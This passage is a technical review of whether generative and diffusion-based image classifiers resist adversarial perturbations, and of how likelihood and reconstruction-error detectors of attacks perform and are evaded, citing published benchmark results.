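- The generator is smooth. In the simplest version, moving the code by a distance t moves the image by at most Lt.
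- The classifier assigns no label to more than half of the images.

Under these assumptions, the share of images whose label a perturbation of size η or less can change is at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)²/2).

For η = 2L, this is 83%. The proof uses the fact that if a region contains half of the high-dimensional Gaussian codes, at least 97.7% of codes lie in the region or within a distance of 2 from it. Most codes therefore have a neighbour with a different label, and the smooth generator maps both codes to similar images.

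The perturbation looks smaller relative to the image as d grows. If images have the same average length as codes, a typical image is about √d long. With L = 1, a perturbation of size 2 is then 20% of the image's length when d = 100, but 2% when d = 10,000.

This result directly challenges the off-manifold conjecture. The perturbed image is itself an output of the generator, so even a perfect density model may not assign it an unusually low density. However, the bound counts every change of label, including correct ones, such as when a small perturbation really turns a 4 into a 9. Under these assumptions, either the classifier makes mistakes or the true classes lie very close together, in which case people's answers would change too.

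The bound also doesn't come close to explaining the attacks that researchers find. On CIFAR-10, Fawzi and colleagues calculated that at least a quarter of images must be vulnerable to perturbations of no more than 10% of the image's length. In their tests, perturbations of about 0.02% were enough to fool two ordinary classifiers on a quarter of images, and 0.2% was enough for an adversarially trained one. So the theory allows classifiers about 50 times as robust as the best one they tested.

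Generators with a separate function for each class may not be subject to the limit, because the image can change abruptly when the class changes. Fawzi and colleagues count such generators as non-smooth. ABS has this structure, so the theorem doesn't directly limit it if the digits really are separate. *Robustness bounds on the successful adversarial examples in probabilistic models* (2024) cites later work that extended the result to other data distributions and derived limits for classifiers with conditional generative models.

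Fawzi and colleagues also prove a result that favours latent search. If any classifier is made to label the closest image that the generator can produce, instead of the input itself, an attacker who may use any perturbation needs one at least half as large as an attacker restricted to the generator's images. With an accurate generator and a perfect search, leaving the manifold therefore reduces the perturbation an attacker needs by at most a factor of two, but the classifier still has to withstand attacks within the manifold.

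### Did density modelling or adversarial training do the work?

By 2022, a generative classifier had matched a discriminative one under attack on CIFAR-10, but it used adversarial training. Yin (2022), in *Generative Robust Classification*, trained ten small networks, one per class. Each learned to give high scores to clean images of its own class and low scores to images of the other classes, even after an attacker had perturbed those images to raise the score. Yin treats the score d_k(x) as the logarithm of an unnormalised density:

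p(x|k) = exp(d_k(x))/Z_k.

The normalising constant Z_k is intractable, so Yin learns a correction for each class and picks the class with the highest corrected score. The baseline is a standard softmax classifier, adversarially trained and with about the same total capacity.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generative | 88.1% | 72.3% |
| Softmax | 90.8% | 70.2% |

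The generative classifier's advantage grew with larger perturbations, although the attacks used to train it had a smaller budget (0.3, against 0.5 for the baseline). Images generated from its scores also resembled the training data more closely (an FID of 50, compared with 62). Yin suggests that the classifier is more robust because it captures what each class looks like.

The two-point lead at a budget of 0.5 is not strong evidence for this. Yin used the test set to decide when to stop training, which can inflate the result. The attack may also have been too weak, because it was designed to raise a wrong class's score but not to lower the right one's. Tramèr and colleagues had used both methods against an earlier classifier of this type and reduced its accuracy from 55% to 37%, below that of ordinary adversarial training. They also pointed out that training this type of classifier doesn't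 teach the right class's network to keep its score high on attacked images.

The method is also less generative than its name suggests. In practice, the classifier compares the outputs of ten adversarially trained networks, each trained to distinguish its own class from the other nine. This is a discriminative task, and training does not require the scores to form a proper density. Correcting for Z_k raised clean accuracy only from 88.12% to 88.15%.

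Most of the robustness therefore probably came from adversarial training. Yin's tests on one of the ten networks support this, since larger perturbations in training made it more robust. To isolate the contribution of density modelling, researchers could train the ten networks without attacks, and train ten ordinary one-against-the-rest classifiers with the same attacks, architecture and data augmentation. ABS is the better evidence that a generative classifier can resist attacks without adversarial training, but only for handwritten digits.

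## Diffusion and autoregressive models as classifiers

Diffusion models reopened the question of whether density modelling can make classifiers robust beyond handwritten digits, because they model natural photographs much better than the small VAEs in ABS do. They are trained to remove Gaussian noise of many strengths, and Tweedie's formula relates their corrections to the gradient of the log density of the noisy images. A diffusion model trained with labels can denoise an image under each class label, and the resulting errors can serve as class scores.

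### Classifying by denoising error

To classify an image x, a diffusion classifier does the following:

1. Choose a noise level σₜ, draw random noise η from a standard Gaussian, and compute the noisy image xₜ = x + σₜη.
2. Run the network on xₜ once for each candidate label y. Its output h(xₜ, σₜ, y) estimates the clean image on the assumption that y is correct.
3. For each label, compute the squared error ‖h(xₜ, σₜ, y) − x‖² and multiply it by a weight wₜ that depends on the noise level.
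4. Repeat for other noise levels and draws, and average the errors for each label.
5. Pick the label with the lowest average.

Some versions compare the predicted noise with the noise that the program added. This gives the same error divided by σₜ².

If each class contained only one image, a perfect denoiser would return that image whatever the noise, and its error would be the squared distance between that image and the input. The classifier would pick the class with the closest image, much as ABS does. Real classes contain many images, so the denoiser has to fill in what the noise has hidden, and it usually does this better when given the correct label.

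Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, give the connection to likelihood:

log p(x|y) ≥ C − Σₜ wₜ E[‖h(xₜ, σₜ, y) − x‖²].

The constant C is the same for every label, so it doesn't affect the choice of label. This bound is an ELBO, like a VAE's, but with noisy images in place of latent codes and a fixed noising process in place of the encoder. An attacker has no learned encoder to target unless the diffusion model works on a VAE's codes, as Stable Diffusion does. As with ABS, comparing labels this way assumes that the bounds are about equally tight.

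A diffusion classifier needs far more computation than an ordinary classifier, which runs once per image. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* describes one that tries 25 noise samples for every class, then 250 for each of the five best. With 1,000 classes, that makes 26,250 network runs for one image.

Chen and colleagues reduced the number of samples by using the same noisy images for every label. Suppose the right label's error is only 5 lower than the next label's, and one noisy image is hard to denoise and adds 20 to the error. Using that image for the right label alone would cause a misclassification, but when every label shares it, most of the extra error cancels. With shared images, eight noise levels were enough to maintain accuracy on CIFAR-10.

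### A good density model with no robustness

Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021), in *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, instead used the likelihood itself as the score. The noising process has a deterministic version, a differential equation that carries each image along a fixed path to a point in Gaussian noise. Apart from numerical error, the image's log-likelihood is exactly the log-density of that end point plus a term for how much the path stretches or squeezes the space around it.

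The model performed very well by the usual standards. It classified 95.04% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95.42% for an ordinary discriminative network. It needed 3.11 bits per colour value to encode images, while the best model of Fetaya and colleagues needed about 3.5. It also assigned blends of two photographs a lower likelihood on average than the photographs, a test that Fetaya and colleagues' flows had failed.

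PGD nevertheless fooled it on all 216 images tested, with both an L∞ budget of 8/255 and an L2 budget of 0.5. The sample was small because one forward and backward pass took about 90 minutes on a GPU. But with no correct answers out of 216, the true accuracy is very unlikely to be above 2%. Gradient masking can't explain the result, because it makes a model look more robust than it is.

The evidence that good density modelling doesn't bring robustness is stronger here than it was for flows. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest two reasons why ABS did better on digits. ABS bases its likelihoods on Euclidean distance, which is a useful measure of similarity for MNIST but not for photographs. A robust generative classifier may also need a small latent code, which their model lacks.

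### The robust diffusion classifier

In 2023, largely the same group as Chen and colleagues reported nearly the opposite result. Their robust diffusion classifier (RDC) first changes the input to raise its likelihood, then classifies it by denoising error. Without training on any attack, it reached 73.24% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255.

Both methods use diffusion models of the same dataset, so density modelling alone can't explain the 73-point gap. One possible explanation is that RDC's score is smoother because it averages errors over many random noise draws, whereas the exact likelihood follows a single path from the unaltered image. Another is that the attacks on RDC were too weak. An attacker has to differentiate through the step that raises the likelihood, which itself uses gradients, and then through many noise levels for every label.

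Diffusion purifiers give good reason to take the second explanation seriously. DiffPure's accuracy under attack fell from 70.6% to 46.8% when Lee and Kim computed better gradients. Liu and Wei found that a purifier's internal noise contributed about 170 times as much variance to its output as small changes to the input did, so an attack that averages too few draws may be guided mostly by the noise. RDC itself averages over many draws, which should reduce this problem. No independent attack seems to have lowered RDC's score, but few researchers may have tried one at full strength.

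The amount of computation required is one obstacle. *ADBM* estimates that RDC takes several hundred times as much computation as a purifier that denoises in one step. *Efficient Image-to-Image Diffusion Classifier for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) tries to reduce the computation by using only four diffusion steps. It evaluates its classifier on the entire test set, while most evaluations of diffusion-based defences use a random subset. The attacks include PGD with 200 steps and 20 noise draws per gradient.

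*Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) adds adversarial training to a diffusion classifier. The method generates adversarial images and fine-tunes the model to denoise them well when conditioned on their correct labels. This may help in practice, but any gain would not show how much robustness comes from modelling natural images alone.

### What a proof can guarantee

Chen and colleagues wanted a guarantee that wouldn't depend on the strength of an attack. They first showed that smoothing limits how fast a diffusion classifier's probabilities can change. The network's output for each colour value lies between 0 and 1, and the score averages over Gaussian noise. When the input moves slightly, the distributions of noisy images before and after largely overlap, so the averages can change only gradually, however erratic the network is.

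If L is the largest possible rate of change, a perturbation of L2 length d lowers the right label's probability by at most Ld and raises another's by at most Ld. The label is safe as long as

d < (p_A − p_B)/(2L),

where p_A is the probability of the chosen label and p_B that of the runner-up. The lead p_A − p_B can't exceed 1, and in their setup this limits the radius to 0.39, which corresponds to L = 1.28. The average certified radius was 0.156, equivalent to a lead of 0.4.

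This argument holds even if the network is a bad density model, though such a network would have smaller leads or choose the wrong labels. Smoothing therefore accounts for some of the robustness, but the proof doesn't cover perturbations as large as those in the RDC test. On CIFAR-10, an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 change of up to 1.74, more than four times the largest radius this argument can certify.

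To certify larger radii, the researchers combined diffusion classifiers with randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the input. A standard diffusion classifier expects a clean image, so they had to adapt it. Their best version handles each copy as follows:

1. Denoise the copy once without specifying a label.
2. Add more noise to the copy, at several levels, and denoise the results under each label.
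3. Vote for the label whose outputs are closest, on a weighted average, to the result of step 1.

The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 images that each system labels correctly with a certified L2 radius of at least the stated size. DensePure is the earlier method that repeatedly denoises each copy and then uses an ordinary classifier.

| System under the vote | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
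| Classifier trained on noisy images | 61.0% | 43.0% | 32.0% | 23.0% |
| DensePure | 76.6% | 64.6% | 50.4% | 37.4% |
| Adapted diffusion classifier | 82.2% | 70.7% | 54.5% | 38.2% |

The diffusion classifier has a clear lead at small radii, but the lead almost disappears at a radius of 1.0. It used 10,000 noisy copies per image, a tenth of what the other methods used, which puts it at a disadvantage at large radii. It also used no extra training data, while DensePure's classifier was trained on a much larger collection of photographs. Purifying each copy and then applying a standard diffusion classifier certified only 68.8% of images at a radius of 0.25, so adapting the score to noisy inputs clearly improved certification.

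On ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, the method certified 38.3% at a radius of 0.5, compared with 29.3% for DensePure without extra data. To handle 1,000 classes, it quickly rules out unlikely labels and uses most of its computation on the rest.

These tests used 512 images from each dataset. According to the paper, certifying each image took a billion network runs for its best CIFAR-10 result. The settings listed there (10,000 copies, 1,000 noise levels and ten labels) multiply to only 100 million runs, but that is still far too many for ordinary use.

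On CIFAR-10, an L2 radius of 0.5 covers every L∞ perturbation up to about 2.3/255, and a radius of 1.0 covers those up to about 4.6/255. Both limits are below 8/255, so RDC's 73.24% robust accuracy at 8/255 has been tested against attacks but not proven.

### Autoregressive image models

An autoregressive model represents an image as a sequence of tokens and predicts each token from the earlier ones. Multiplying the predicted probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole sequence without a bound or noise samples. A classifier can compute this likelihood under each label and pick the label with the highest value.

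*Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* uses a model that predicts a coarse version of the image first and then finer ones. The model represents each image with 680 tokens, but the first 55 are often enough to rule out very different classes, such as a hen when the picture shows a fish. The method then computes the full likelihood only for the remaining classes. On 100 ImageNet classes, it came within one percentage point of a diffusion classifier's accuracy with 89 times less computation.

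Part of that accuracy comes from extra training that raises an image's likelihood under its own label and lowers it under others, relative to the original model. This addresses the problem Fetaya and colleagues identified, that maximum-likelihood training does little to make a model use the label.

One experiment gives reason to doubt that these classifiers resist attacks. The researchers added a little Gaussian noise to the features that the model converts into tokens. The decoded images looked almost the same, but 69% of the tokens changed, and so did the likelihoods. Averaging over several noisy versions improved clean accuracy.

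If random noise changes so many tokens, an adversarially chosen perturbation might do more harm. An attacker can target the learned encoder that produces the tokens, but its quantiser blocks ordinary gradients. A standard PGD attack would therefore be as weak a test here as it is for vector-quantised VAEs.

### Natural shifts are a different test

Generative classifiers have a better record on distribution shifts that are not adversarial. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) report that diffusion and autoregressive classifiers achieved the best results to date on all five of the standard image and text distribution-shift benchmarks they tested.

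Their explanation is that discriminative classifiers can learn shortcuts, features that happen to predict the label in training. If most training photographs of cows show grass, a discriminative classifier may rely on the grass and ignore the cow. A generative classifier has to model both, so the cow still affects its decision when the background is a beach.

This doesn't imply resistance to adversarial perturbations. The beach photograph is an ordinary image that lacks a familiar clue, while an attacker searches for the smallest change that reverses the scores. Modelling every feature could even give the attacker more features to exploit. Researchers have published results on generative text classifiers under natural shifts, but apparently none under adversarial attacks.

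Other studies found that diffusion classifiers rely more on shape than on texture and make mistakes similar to people's. These findings, too, are about behaviour on non-adversarial images.

Even for natural shifts, the benefit depends on the model and the type of shift. On CIFAR-10 images with common corruptions such as blur and noise, the score-based classifier of Zimmermann and colleagues scored 76.2%, compared with 74.4% for the discriminative network. Without the noise corruptions, it scored 75.7% and the discriminative network scored 80.2%. The advantage came entirely from noise, which the score-based model had learned to remove in training. The autoregressive image classifier didn't show the robustness to natural shifts reported for diffusion classifiers.

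### Diffusion models as a base for ordinary classifiers

A diffusion model can also supply features to a discriminative classifier. Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, added a little noise to each image, ran it through a frozen diffusion model trained without labels, and trained a small classifier on the network's internal features. This takes much less compute than adversarial training, but they acknowledge that it is less accurate than the best adversarially trained networks.

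In their CIFAR-10 results, one version scored 44% under APGD, an automatic form of PGD, but 56% under AutoAttack, a suite that includes APGD. This is a warning sign because AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if every attack fails, so accuracy under it shouldn't be higher than under APGD alone unless the settings differ or random noise interferes.

Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, re-evaluated one version of a diffusion-based classifier with gradients averaged over the noise, and its accuracy fell from 46.0% to 17.3%. When they fixed the noise in a similar classifier, the diffusion features still resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network's features did, but the classifier needed adversarial training to be competitive.

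Huang and colleagues use a diffusion model only during training. Standard adversarial training finds a damaging perturbation for each image and teaches the classifier to label the perturbed image correctly. They build on a version that adds millions of synthetic images from a diffusion model. They also reward the classifier if its features for the attacked image can predict the diffusion model's features for a slightly noisy copy of the original image. They discard the diffusion model after training, so it doesn't slow classification.

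The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack. The L∞ budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Network | With synthetic images | With diffusion features too |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 67.3% | 67.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 71.3% | 72.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Vision transformer | 36.5% | 37.4% |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-B | 54.3% | 56.4% |

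The gains are small but consistent, and clean accuracy rose too. The synthetic images matter more. With the recipe's WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, increasing the number of synthetic images from one million to 20 million and training for longer raised accuracy under attack from 63.4% to 67.3%.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the benefit comes merely from seeing noisy images. They replaced the diffusion model with a network of the same design that they had trained to classify noisy images. Accuracy under attack was 62.6% with this network, 64.1% with diffusion features, and 63.4% with neither. This is some of the best evidence that generative training itself helps, although diffusion features added only 0.7 percentage points over using neither.

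*Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) uses adversarial examples to train a single network as both a classifier and an energy-based density model. It reports 90.39% accuracy on clean images and 68.76% under attack. The usual checks found no sign of gradient masking, since accuracy fell as the attack budget grew and multi-step attacks did more damage than single-step ones. As with Yin's generative classifier, adversarial training may account for most of the robustness.

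### The comparison at the same budget

RobustBench, the standard leaderboard for adversarial robustness, can't be used to compare diffusion classifiers with adversarially trained ones. It excludes defences that use randomness or an optimisation loop when classifying, because adaptive attacks have often broken such defences, and RDC uses both. The next table instead collects published CIFAR-10 results. All the adversarially trained networks in it were trained against L∞ attacks.

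| Classifier | Clean | L∞ 8/255 | L2 0.5 | Evidence under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact diffusion likelihood (2021) | 95.0% | 0% | 0% | PGD, 216 images |
| RDC (2023) | — | 73.2% | — | Its developers' attacks |
| Adapted diffusion classifier with a vote (2024) | 91.2% | — | 70.7% | Proof, 512 images |
| Adversarially trained, no diffusion model | 84.6% | 55.3% | 62.3% | AutoAttack |
| Adversarially trained, 50 million synthetic images | 94.4% | 71.3% | 72.0% | AutoAttack |
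| Same, with diffusion features | 95.1% | 72.0% | 73.7% | AutoAttack |

At 8/255, RDC leads the best adversarially trained network in the table by about one point. Its score equals 375 correct classifications out of 512, the sample size that Chen and colleagues used in 2024. If RDC's sample was the same size, the margin of error is about four points either way, so the results are effectively tied even if the attacks on RDC were as strong as possible.

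Under L2, the certified classifier comes within three points of the best network in the table, and its accuracy is guaranteed against every attack within the radius. An attack stronger than AutoAttack might still lower the accuracy of the adversarially trained networks. But those networks were also trained for a norm other than L2. Zimmermann and colleagues list an earlier adversarially trained classifier at 82.3% under L∞ and 66.6% under L2, but the two columns are probably swapped, since no L∞ result in the table above comes close to 82%. If so, adversarial training had reached about 82% at an L2 budget of 0.5 by 2021.

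A fair comparison could start from a single diffusion model trained on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. One team would use it as a classifier and the other would use it to generate images for adversarial training, so both would depend on the same real data. The comparison should also use networks of similar size and report computation for training and classification separately, because adversarial training does most of its computation once, while a diffusion classifier repeats its computation for every image. If the diffusion classifier may run its network thousands of times, the other team should be allowed an ensemble or a vote with the same total computation.

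The attacks on the two classifiers should be equally thorough. Each should use exact gradients through the whole system, average over enough noise draws, and try several losses and random starts on the same test images. Both classifiers should also be tested against perturbations bounded in a norm that neither was trained to resist.

Researchers could test what density modelling adds by using the same diffusion model to classify images by exact likelihood and by denoising error, with equally strong attacks on both methods. If only classification by denoising error proved robust, the averaging over noise would be responsible. Researchers could then train a discriminative network on noisy images and average its outputs over the same noise levels to measure how much of that robustness requires a generative model.

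## Using likelihood or reconstruction error to detect attacks

A density model that fails as a classifier might still detect attacks. When Zimmermann and colleagues classified images by exact diffusion likelihood, every attacked image got a wrong label, but the model might still have given those images lower probability than ordinary ones. A system that detects an attack doesn't need to find the right label, because it can refuse to answer or pass the image to a person.

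### Two alarms and a threshold

A likelihood detector flags an input x when −log p(x) exceeds a threshold τ. With a VAE, the ELBO replaces log p(x). A reconstruction detector flags x when the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² is too large, on the assumption that an autoencoder trained on normal data reconstructs anything else badly.

Lowering τ catches more attacks but also flags more clean inputs. Developers usually run the alarm on clean data and choose τ to give a false-alarm rate they can accept. Li and colleagues used 5%. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) instead ranks each new image among the training images by likelihood. If 499 of 50,000 training images are no more likely than the new one, its p-value is 500/50,001, or about 0.01.

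When attacks are rare, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a service receives 100,000 images a day, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector catches 95% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It raises 95 real alarms and 4,995 false ones. A stricter threshold might cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1% but catch only 60% of attacks, which gives 60 real alarms, about 100 false ones, and 40 missed attacks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) advise researchers to report at least the detection rate at 1% false alarms, because a useful detector and a useless one can have the same accuracy.

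### Evidence that attacks lower the likelihood

Song and colleagues trained a PixelCNN on clean CIFAR-10 images, then measured the likelihood of images that attackers had changed by up to 8/255 per pixel to fool a separate classifier. The attacked images typically had likelihoods several orders of magnitude lower than clean ones, even though the PixelCNN was trained without the attacks or the classifier. A test based on likelihood rank worked best against FGSM and an iterated version of it. The signal was weaker for Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, which search for smaller perturbations.

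A likelihood threshold catches an attack only if the attack lowers the image's likelihood a lot, because clean images already vary widely in likelihood. A millionfold drop is only 20 bits, or 0.006 bits for each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image. *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models* (Pope, Balaji and Feizi, 2019) shows a clean frog image that takes 1.6 bits per value under a model that averages 3.4. An attack could make that image trillions of times less probable and still leave it far more probable than the average clean image.

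Random noise also lowered the likelihood in Song and colleagues' tests, though it did little harm to the classifier. The detector therefore responds to unnatural fine detail, whether or not that detail is harmful. The attackers knew the classifier's weights but ignored the PixelCNN, so they had no reason to avoid such detail. PixelDefend's other component, the purifier, failed against attackers who took it into account.

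Li and colleagues tested three detectors on their generative classifiers. The first flags images with a low p(x), the second flags those with a low joint probability of the image and its predicted label, and the third flags those whose label probabilities differ from what the classifier usually gives for that label. The first attackers again did not try to evade the detectors. On MNIST, the first two detectors caught FGSM attacks with perturbations of 0.3 or more, which visibly distort the digits. On photographs of aeroplanes and frogs, they missed attacks with perturbations of 0.1, even though people could see the changes.

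The third alarm detected over 95% of Carlini–Wagner attacks on MNIST. That attack stops when the wrong label is barely ahead, which leaves the label probabilities unusually uncertain. An attacker could probably avoid the alarm by continuing until the wrong label has a larger lead. The alarm also works with discriminative classifiers, so its success is not evidence for density modelling.

### Density models that prefer the wrong images

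Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found a more basic problem that involves no attacker. They trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on one set of images and measured the likelihood it assigned to another set in bits, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

| Training images | Test images | Bits per value |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | CIFAR-10 | 3.46 |
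| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 2.39 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | Fashion-MNIST | 2.96 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST (digits) | 1.83 |

A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gave images of house numbers an average log-likelihood about 3,300 bits higher than that of CIFAR-10 test images. PixelCNNs and VAEs had the same problem. However, a Glow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images higher likelihoods. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the effect in flows partly to the means and variances of the two datasets. A detector that flags only low likelihoods would miss most of the house numbers.

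One remedy divides the likelihood by that of a second model, trained on perturbed images, to cancel out what the two have in common. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) shows that this can be fragile. In one version, a random image of a house number scored as more anomalous than a random CIFAR-10 image 91% of the time. After the researchers darkened the house numbers to a fifth of their brightness, this fell to 30%, which is worse than guessing. Another version failed on brightened images instead, while a third held up much better, scoring between 65% and 96%. An attacker could try all such changes and use one that evades detection.

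### Why the most probable image is not a typical one

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, offer an explanation based on high-dimensional geometry. In a Gaussian centred on a plain grey image, where each of 3,072 colour values varies independently with a standard deviation of one unit, the grey image has the highest density. But the squared distance of a random sample from the centre averages 3,072, so the distance is about √3,072, or 55 units, and is almost always between 53 and 58.

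The density at the centre is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times the density 55 units away. The model still almost never produces anything like the grey image, because there is so little space near the centre. In 3,072 dimensions, doubling the radius of a thin shell multiplies its volume by 2³⁰⁷¹. This growth in volume outweighs the fall in density until the radius reaches about 55. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) describes the same mismatch between the regions of highest density and the inputs people would call normal.

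Nalisnick and colleagues therefore test whether an input's log-likelihood is close to its usual value, and reject inputs that are too probable as well as those that are too improbable:

accept if |−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε.

H is the model's entropy, the average of −log p(x). They estimate it from the training set and set ε by resampling held-out data. The test worked in several of the difficult cases, but its results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between types of model. Li and colleagues suggest a similar upper limit on likelihood for their own alarms but didn't test one. More recent detectors, such as *SCOPED* (2025) for diffusion models, also use typicality.

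The test can't establish that an image is normal, because it checks only one number. In the Gaussian example, making every value in the grey image exactly one standard deviation brighter produces another plain image that the model would never produce. This image passes the test perfectly because it lies √3,072 units from the centre. An attacker who can adjust an image's likelihood can therefore pass the test by stopping at the right value.

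### Attacks on the likelihood itself

Pope and colleagues showed that attackers can raise or lower an image's likelihood. They used PGD to make real photographs improbable. The table gives the average bits per value for Glow on CIFAR-10. They trained the hybrid model on equal numbers of clean and attacked images.

| Largest change per pixel (out of 255) | Ordinary training | Hybrid training |
|---|---|---|
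| 0 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 14 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 320 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 2,000,000 | 5.9 |

Random noise has a much smaller effect than an attack with the same budget. On RealNVP, another flow model, trained on faces, noise raised the average from 2.9 to 5.8 bits, while the attack raised it to 24.9.

Pope and colleagues' analysis of a Gaussian model shows why the likelihood is so sensitive. The worst perturbation of the mean image is along the direction in which the data vary least, and there are many directions in which photographs hardly vary. Moving a distance t from the mean in a direction with variance v lowers the log-density by t²/(2v). With t = 0.1, the drop is 0.5 nats if v = 0.01 but 50 nats if v = 0.0001.

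This attack could cause so many false alarms that the detector's owner switches it off, though it doesn't hide anything. The opposite attack altered images of pure noise so that the model assigned them a high likelihood. After changes of up to 8/255, Glow assigned one such image 4.2 bits per value, not far from the average for real photographs.

Hybrid training almost removes the first problem and does little harm to results on clean images. But it does this by teaching the model to give perturbed images a high likelihood, which also narrows the gap between clean and perturbed images that a detector relies on. The published results for hybrid training don't include the attack that makes the model give noise a high likelihood.

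### Autoencoder alarms in use

Engineers use autoencoders to look for network intrusions, manufacturing defects, abnormalities in medical images, building damage and suspicious events in surveillance video (Bouman and Heskes, 2025, *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*). Most of these uses have no separate classifier, so an attacker only has to evade the autoencoder.

Bouman and Heskes prove that a linear autoencoder can perfectly reconstruct inputs that are arbitrarily far from the training data. For example, if all normal data lie on the line x₁ = x₂ with both coordinates between 0 and 1, an autoencoder with a one-dimensional code learns to project onto that line. The point (1,000, 1,000) is also on the line, so its reconstruction error is zero. Networks with ReLU activations, which are piecewise linear, can behave the same way outside the range of the training data.

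Bouman and Heskes found a similar failure in a convolutional autoencoder trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7. They searched its two-dimensional latent space for a point that decodes to an image the network reconstructs well, and found one whose image resembled none of the three digits. The image's reconstruction loss was 0.014, while the lowest loss for any normal digit was 8.47. Regions of latent space that produce such images didn't appear in every run, and sometimes vanished after one epoch and came back after the next. They recommend searching for these regions before relying on a detector, using PGD if the latent space is large.

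A detector based on reconstruction error has an advantage against Type I attacks. These attacks change the input drastically while keeping the reconstruction the same, so the reconstruction error becomes very large.

Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, studied PANDA, an attack that turns 235 network packets into a black-and-white image with one row per packet. This lets an attacker use gradients from an autoencoder trained on harmless traffic. The attack changes only the 32 columns that encode the time between packets, leaving addresses, ports and packet lengths unchanged.

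The attack clearly shifted the reconstruction error of the images in memory. But real packets need timestamps in whole microseconds that never decrease, and when Bunzel and Siwakoti saved the traffic as packets and read it back, the error returned almost to its original, suspicious value. An attack that respected these constraints during the search might survive being saved as packets.

Bunzel and Siwakoti also built two detectors for the attack. One measures how much of the reconstruction error falls in the timing columns. It missed 111 of 39,058 attacked samples and raised two false alarms on the same number of clean ones, but the attacked samples were the images in memory, which no network would carry. It also caught only 28% of port scans on one device, a smart bulb. The other detector uses a second autoencoder on the timing data alone. It missed 19 of 1,342 samples that had been converted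 to packets, but most of those could probably no longer evade the original system.

In all these tests, the attacker didn't know about the new detectors. Bunzel and Siwakoti acknowledge that an attacker who knew about them, or who altered other fields, might evade them. There seem to be no comparable attack results from 2025 or 2026 for autoencoder alarms in industry or medicine.

### Fooling the classifier and the alarm together

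When a detector protects a classifier, the attacker needs a single perturbation δ that changes the label and keeps the detector's score s(x + δ) below the threshold τ. The smallest perturbation that does both is at least as large as the smallest one that changes the label. How much larger it is depends on whether the changes that fool the classifier also raise the score.

Suppose the classifier's output and the detector's anomaly score both respond linearly to the perturbation, and the image is already at the detection threshold. The attacker takes the best direction for fooling the classifier and removes the component that would raise the anomaly score. If the two gradients have a cosine similarity of ρ, the perturbation has to be 1/√(1 − ρ²) times as long to have the same effect on the classifier, which is 15% longer for ρ = 0.5 and 2.3 times as long for ρ = 0.9. In thousands of dimensions,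 two unrelated gradients are almost at right angles, so the perturbation would barely have to be longer to evade the detector.

Carlini and Wagner measured the increase for real detectors. They attacked ten detectors from seven papers and defeated all of them. Their usual method treats the detector's alarm as an extra class and runs an ordinary targeted attack, which must then avoid that class too. The table shows the average L2 size of the perturbation for five cases.

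| What the detector uses | Images | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extra "adversarial" class | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Density of the classifier's hidden features | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Disagreement between randomised networks | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| A second network reading inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Disagreement between randomised networks | CIFAR-10 | About 0.2 | 1.1 |

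On MNIST, the two largest perturbations were starting to become noticeable. On CIFAR-10, even the fivefold increase left the changes invisible.

Of the ten detectors Carlini and Wagner tested, the density detector is the closest to one that flags inputs with low likelihood. To beat it on MNIST, they first fooled the classifier, then adjusted the image until its density was above the median for training images. On CIFAR-10 they didn't need the second step, because 80% of adversarial images made without it already had a higher density than the originals.

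Another detector checks the principal components that vary least in the data. This is similar to checking reconstruction error, since a linear autoencoder discards those components. The detector caught ordinary attacks on MNIST because they altered the border pixels, which are nearly always black in real digits. It failed on CIFAR-10. An attacker who changes only the components that the linear autoencoder keeps doesn't alter the reconstruction error. On MNIST, a convolutional network limited to the kept components was no harder to fool than an ordinary one.

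The choice of loss also mattered when attacking the randomised networks. Carlini and Wagner's first attack left 60% of the adversarial images detectable. Their second attack averaged the loss over many fixed random draws and succeeded 98% of the time.

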